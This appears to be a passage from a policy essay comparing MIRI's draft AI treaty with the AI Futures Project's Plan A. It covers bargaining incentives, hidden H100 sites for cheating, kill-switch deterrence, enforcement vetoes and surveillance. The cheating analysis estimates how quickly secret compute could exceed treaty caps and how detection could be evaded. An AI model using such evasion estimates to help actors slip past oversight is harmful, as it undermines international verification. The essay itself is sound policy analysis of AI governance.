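In the scenario, China signs because by 2029 it is well behind in AI and computing power and fears falling further back. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself this way. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does.

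The reply is right about each side separately, but both must want a deal at the same time. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to each power and a race is worth 90 in total. If the United States expects 65 from the race and China expects 25, only China signs. If each expects 45, both sign. So the best time for either treaty is when the two powers are close in the race and both know it.

### What a breach would gain

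A party that cheated could exceed MIRI's training cap quickly, but it would gain little unless it went far beyond the cap. The table applies the draft's assumption about H100 chip speed to larger hidden sites.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (the cap) | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
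| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. With 10,000, a training run a thousand times over the cap would take more than three years, which gives spies and informants a fair chance of finding the site. With 100,000, the run would take four months, so they would have much less time to find it.

Plan A's figure of 98.5% would leave about 300,000 of the world's present stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips untracked. Scher and colleagues argue, in defending their own search for old chips, that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. The untracked share should fall as monitored factories produce more chips, unless someone builds a secret factory. The outline of Plan A assumes that untrackable computing power will not become feasible for about ten years.

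The chance of collapse also makes cheating more attractive, because each side has less future cooperation to lose. If the 48% is spread evenly over the decade, the agreement has about a 6% chance of failing each year, whatever a government does. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, this reduces the longest tolerable detection lag from six periods to four.

### If the deal collapses

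Plan A slows the improvement of algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this could make the deal's collapse worse than never having a deal. If the deal collapsed, a power could use AI to improve its algorithms on far more chips than it has today, and the resulting jump in capability could be much faster.

How much the risk of collapse matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose a deal has a 48% chance of collapsing, and the risk of extinction is 2% if it holds. For an optimist who puts the risk at 10% with no deal and 30% after a collapse, the deal raises the total risk from 10% to about 15%. For a pessimist who puts it at 50% with no deal and 60% after a collapse, the deal lowers the total risk from 50% to 30%. A deal therefore appeals most to governments that are already very worried about AI,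 and so far neither Washington nor Beijing has acted that way.

The plan relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, which would let each power disable the other's chips if the deal breaks down. In Forethought's example, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages. Unlike the threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, this one would depend on shutdown mechanisms that both sides had agreed to install.

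However, the switches would not work on hidden chips. If both powers disabled everything they had declared, the one that had hidden more would have most of the remaining computing power. The effectiveness of the threat is therefore limited by how well undeclared sites can be found.

MIRI's draft agreement should leave less potential for a burst of AI progress if it fails, because it restricts algorithms as well as training and lets the Council limit chip production. But Scher and colleagues concede that as long as the chips exist, a country could leave the agreement and advance its AI quickly. If the chips and factories were destroyed, that country would first have to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding them. The draft keeps the chips because people could still use them for safe AI.

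### Who would punish a breach

Under the MIRI draft, any member can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must open it within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, could each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946.

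If the Council is deadlocked, the draft still lets a member act alone by taking "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, against anyone who appears to be developing superintelligence. Members promise not to retaliate if the action is proportionate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could veto its verdict. Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore depend on the same threats of sabotage as it would without a treaty, and a nuclear power under attack might retaliate despite its promise.

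The exit rules have the same weakness, because few governments would hand over their chips just when they had decided they needed them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. For governments that want more security, they suggest kill switches or data centres in third countries, which would bring their draft close to Plan A.

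*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers nothing milder than a kill switch, which is easier to use than a bomber. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The post asks why any government would give a rival such power over its economy without knowing how they would settle such disputes.

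One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He added that open research and kill switches would improve on the present even if governments had to work out the rest as they went. That may be true of a deal already in force, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments would not sign one like this.

One side might also lose more than the other. Suppose both economies produce 100, and 40 of the American output and 20 of the Chinese output depend on AI chips. If each side switched off the other's chips, the United States would be left with 60 and China with 80. China might then be tempted to start a dispute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The post adds that the two sides might disagree about when a danger had arisen, a problem critics also raised about sabotage threats.

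A graded version would partly solve this problem. If a power could stop a hundredth of its rival's chips for a week, it could punish a minor breach without wrecking both economies. A short return to racing can deter cheating in a similar way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Cheaper methods and new powers

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run that would take 10,000 hidden H100 chips more than three years today would take them about 43 days three years from now. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold. Their draft treaty therefore bans AI research, though they say they dislike the ban. Governments would enforce it partly by interviewing researchers, about 5,000 of whom work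 at the leading AI companies.

Plan A would have companies publish what they discover. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that controls on large data centres would then not help. Others reply that the plan tries to slow work on algorithms, and that most such progress depends on a lot of computing power. The project adds that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but it is open to stricter rules if governments want them.

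One critic would let American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories while keeping discoveries from everyone else. Another commenter points out that if both governments learned of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if both were too frightened to try. Sharing discoveries openly would at least alert everyone that the danger had arrived, but it would also show them how to create it.

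A commenter who worked on the project prefers a variant of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly. He thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave less built-up potential for sudden AI progress if the limits failed. The AI Futures Project describes a longer halt, called Plan S, as a serious option that might be better than Plan A.

New powers would strain both designs. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could admit another state with a strong AI industry, but that state would also have a veto. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a member state. It could instead declare itself bound by the rules, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

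Plan A would probably create more competitors, because open research helps followers. Two powers need two kill switches, one for each to hold over the other, but five powers that wanted the same protection would need 20. If each switch had a 1% chance per year of someone using it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from 2% a year to 18%.

### The power it would give governments

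Both plans would give governments far more control over computing. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft could help an authoritarian government by centralising chips and tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it. If it is far off, people would live with the surveillance for decades before the danger was close.

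One criticism of Plan A is that its inspectors would have physical access to the data passing through AI systems, at a time when most of the economy runs on them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the plan's limits on companies' computing power: the equivalent of 100,000 H100s with a full guarantee that customers' data won't be kept, 100 million with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If companies used all three allowances in full, only about 0.1% of the computing power would come with any privacy guarantee. The plan would also ban new advanced models that people can download and run themselves.

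Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules on chips to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison works for the sale of chips but is weaker for the data, because counting pills does not give a pharmacy inspector a way to read what patients tell their doctors.

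In a reply to the post, the plan's author said Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. He thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, except the longer halt of Plan S, with fewer companies at the frontier and less public knowledge of what they do. Another commenter doubts that any such safeguard would last, because for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that keeps it for the governments in charge, and they would choose that one. The author answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much better than one dictator. But neither power gains from protecting the other's citizens, so the privacy rules lack the mutual threat that is supposed to enforce the rest of the deal.

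### What each plan leaves open

Both agreements would be very deep by the standard of Downs and colleagues. The MIRI draft would require governments to give up most progress in AI, and Plan A would require them to let a rival switch off much of their economy.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Forbidden | Allowed after a pause, with published methods |
| Who changes the rules | The Council, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining |
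| If the two leaders disagree | The existing rule normally stays | No set procedure |
| Main threat against a cheat | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Loss of its chips |
| When superintelligence may arrive | When the Council lifts the ban | 2040 |

The draft leaves many technical details to later annexes, including the precise definition of an AI chip, and leaves the coalition's technical body to work out how to check sensitive sites such as military data centres. But unlike Plan A, it specifies what happens when the leaders cannot agree. A company with a borderline discovery must wait if they deadlock, whereas a deadlock under Plan A could lead to a crisis between two nuclear powers.

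The Council's consensus rule also makes the MIRI halt hard to end. Either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, for instance because it expected to lose the race that would follow. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have been solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) for years and broadly agree on the methods, but they leave the exact conditions open.
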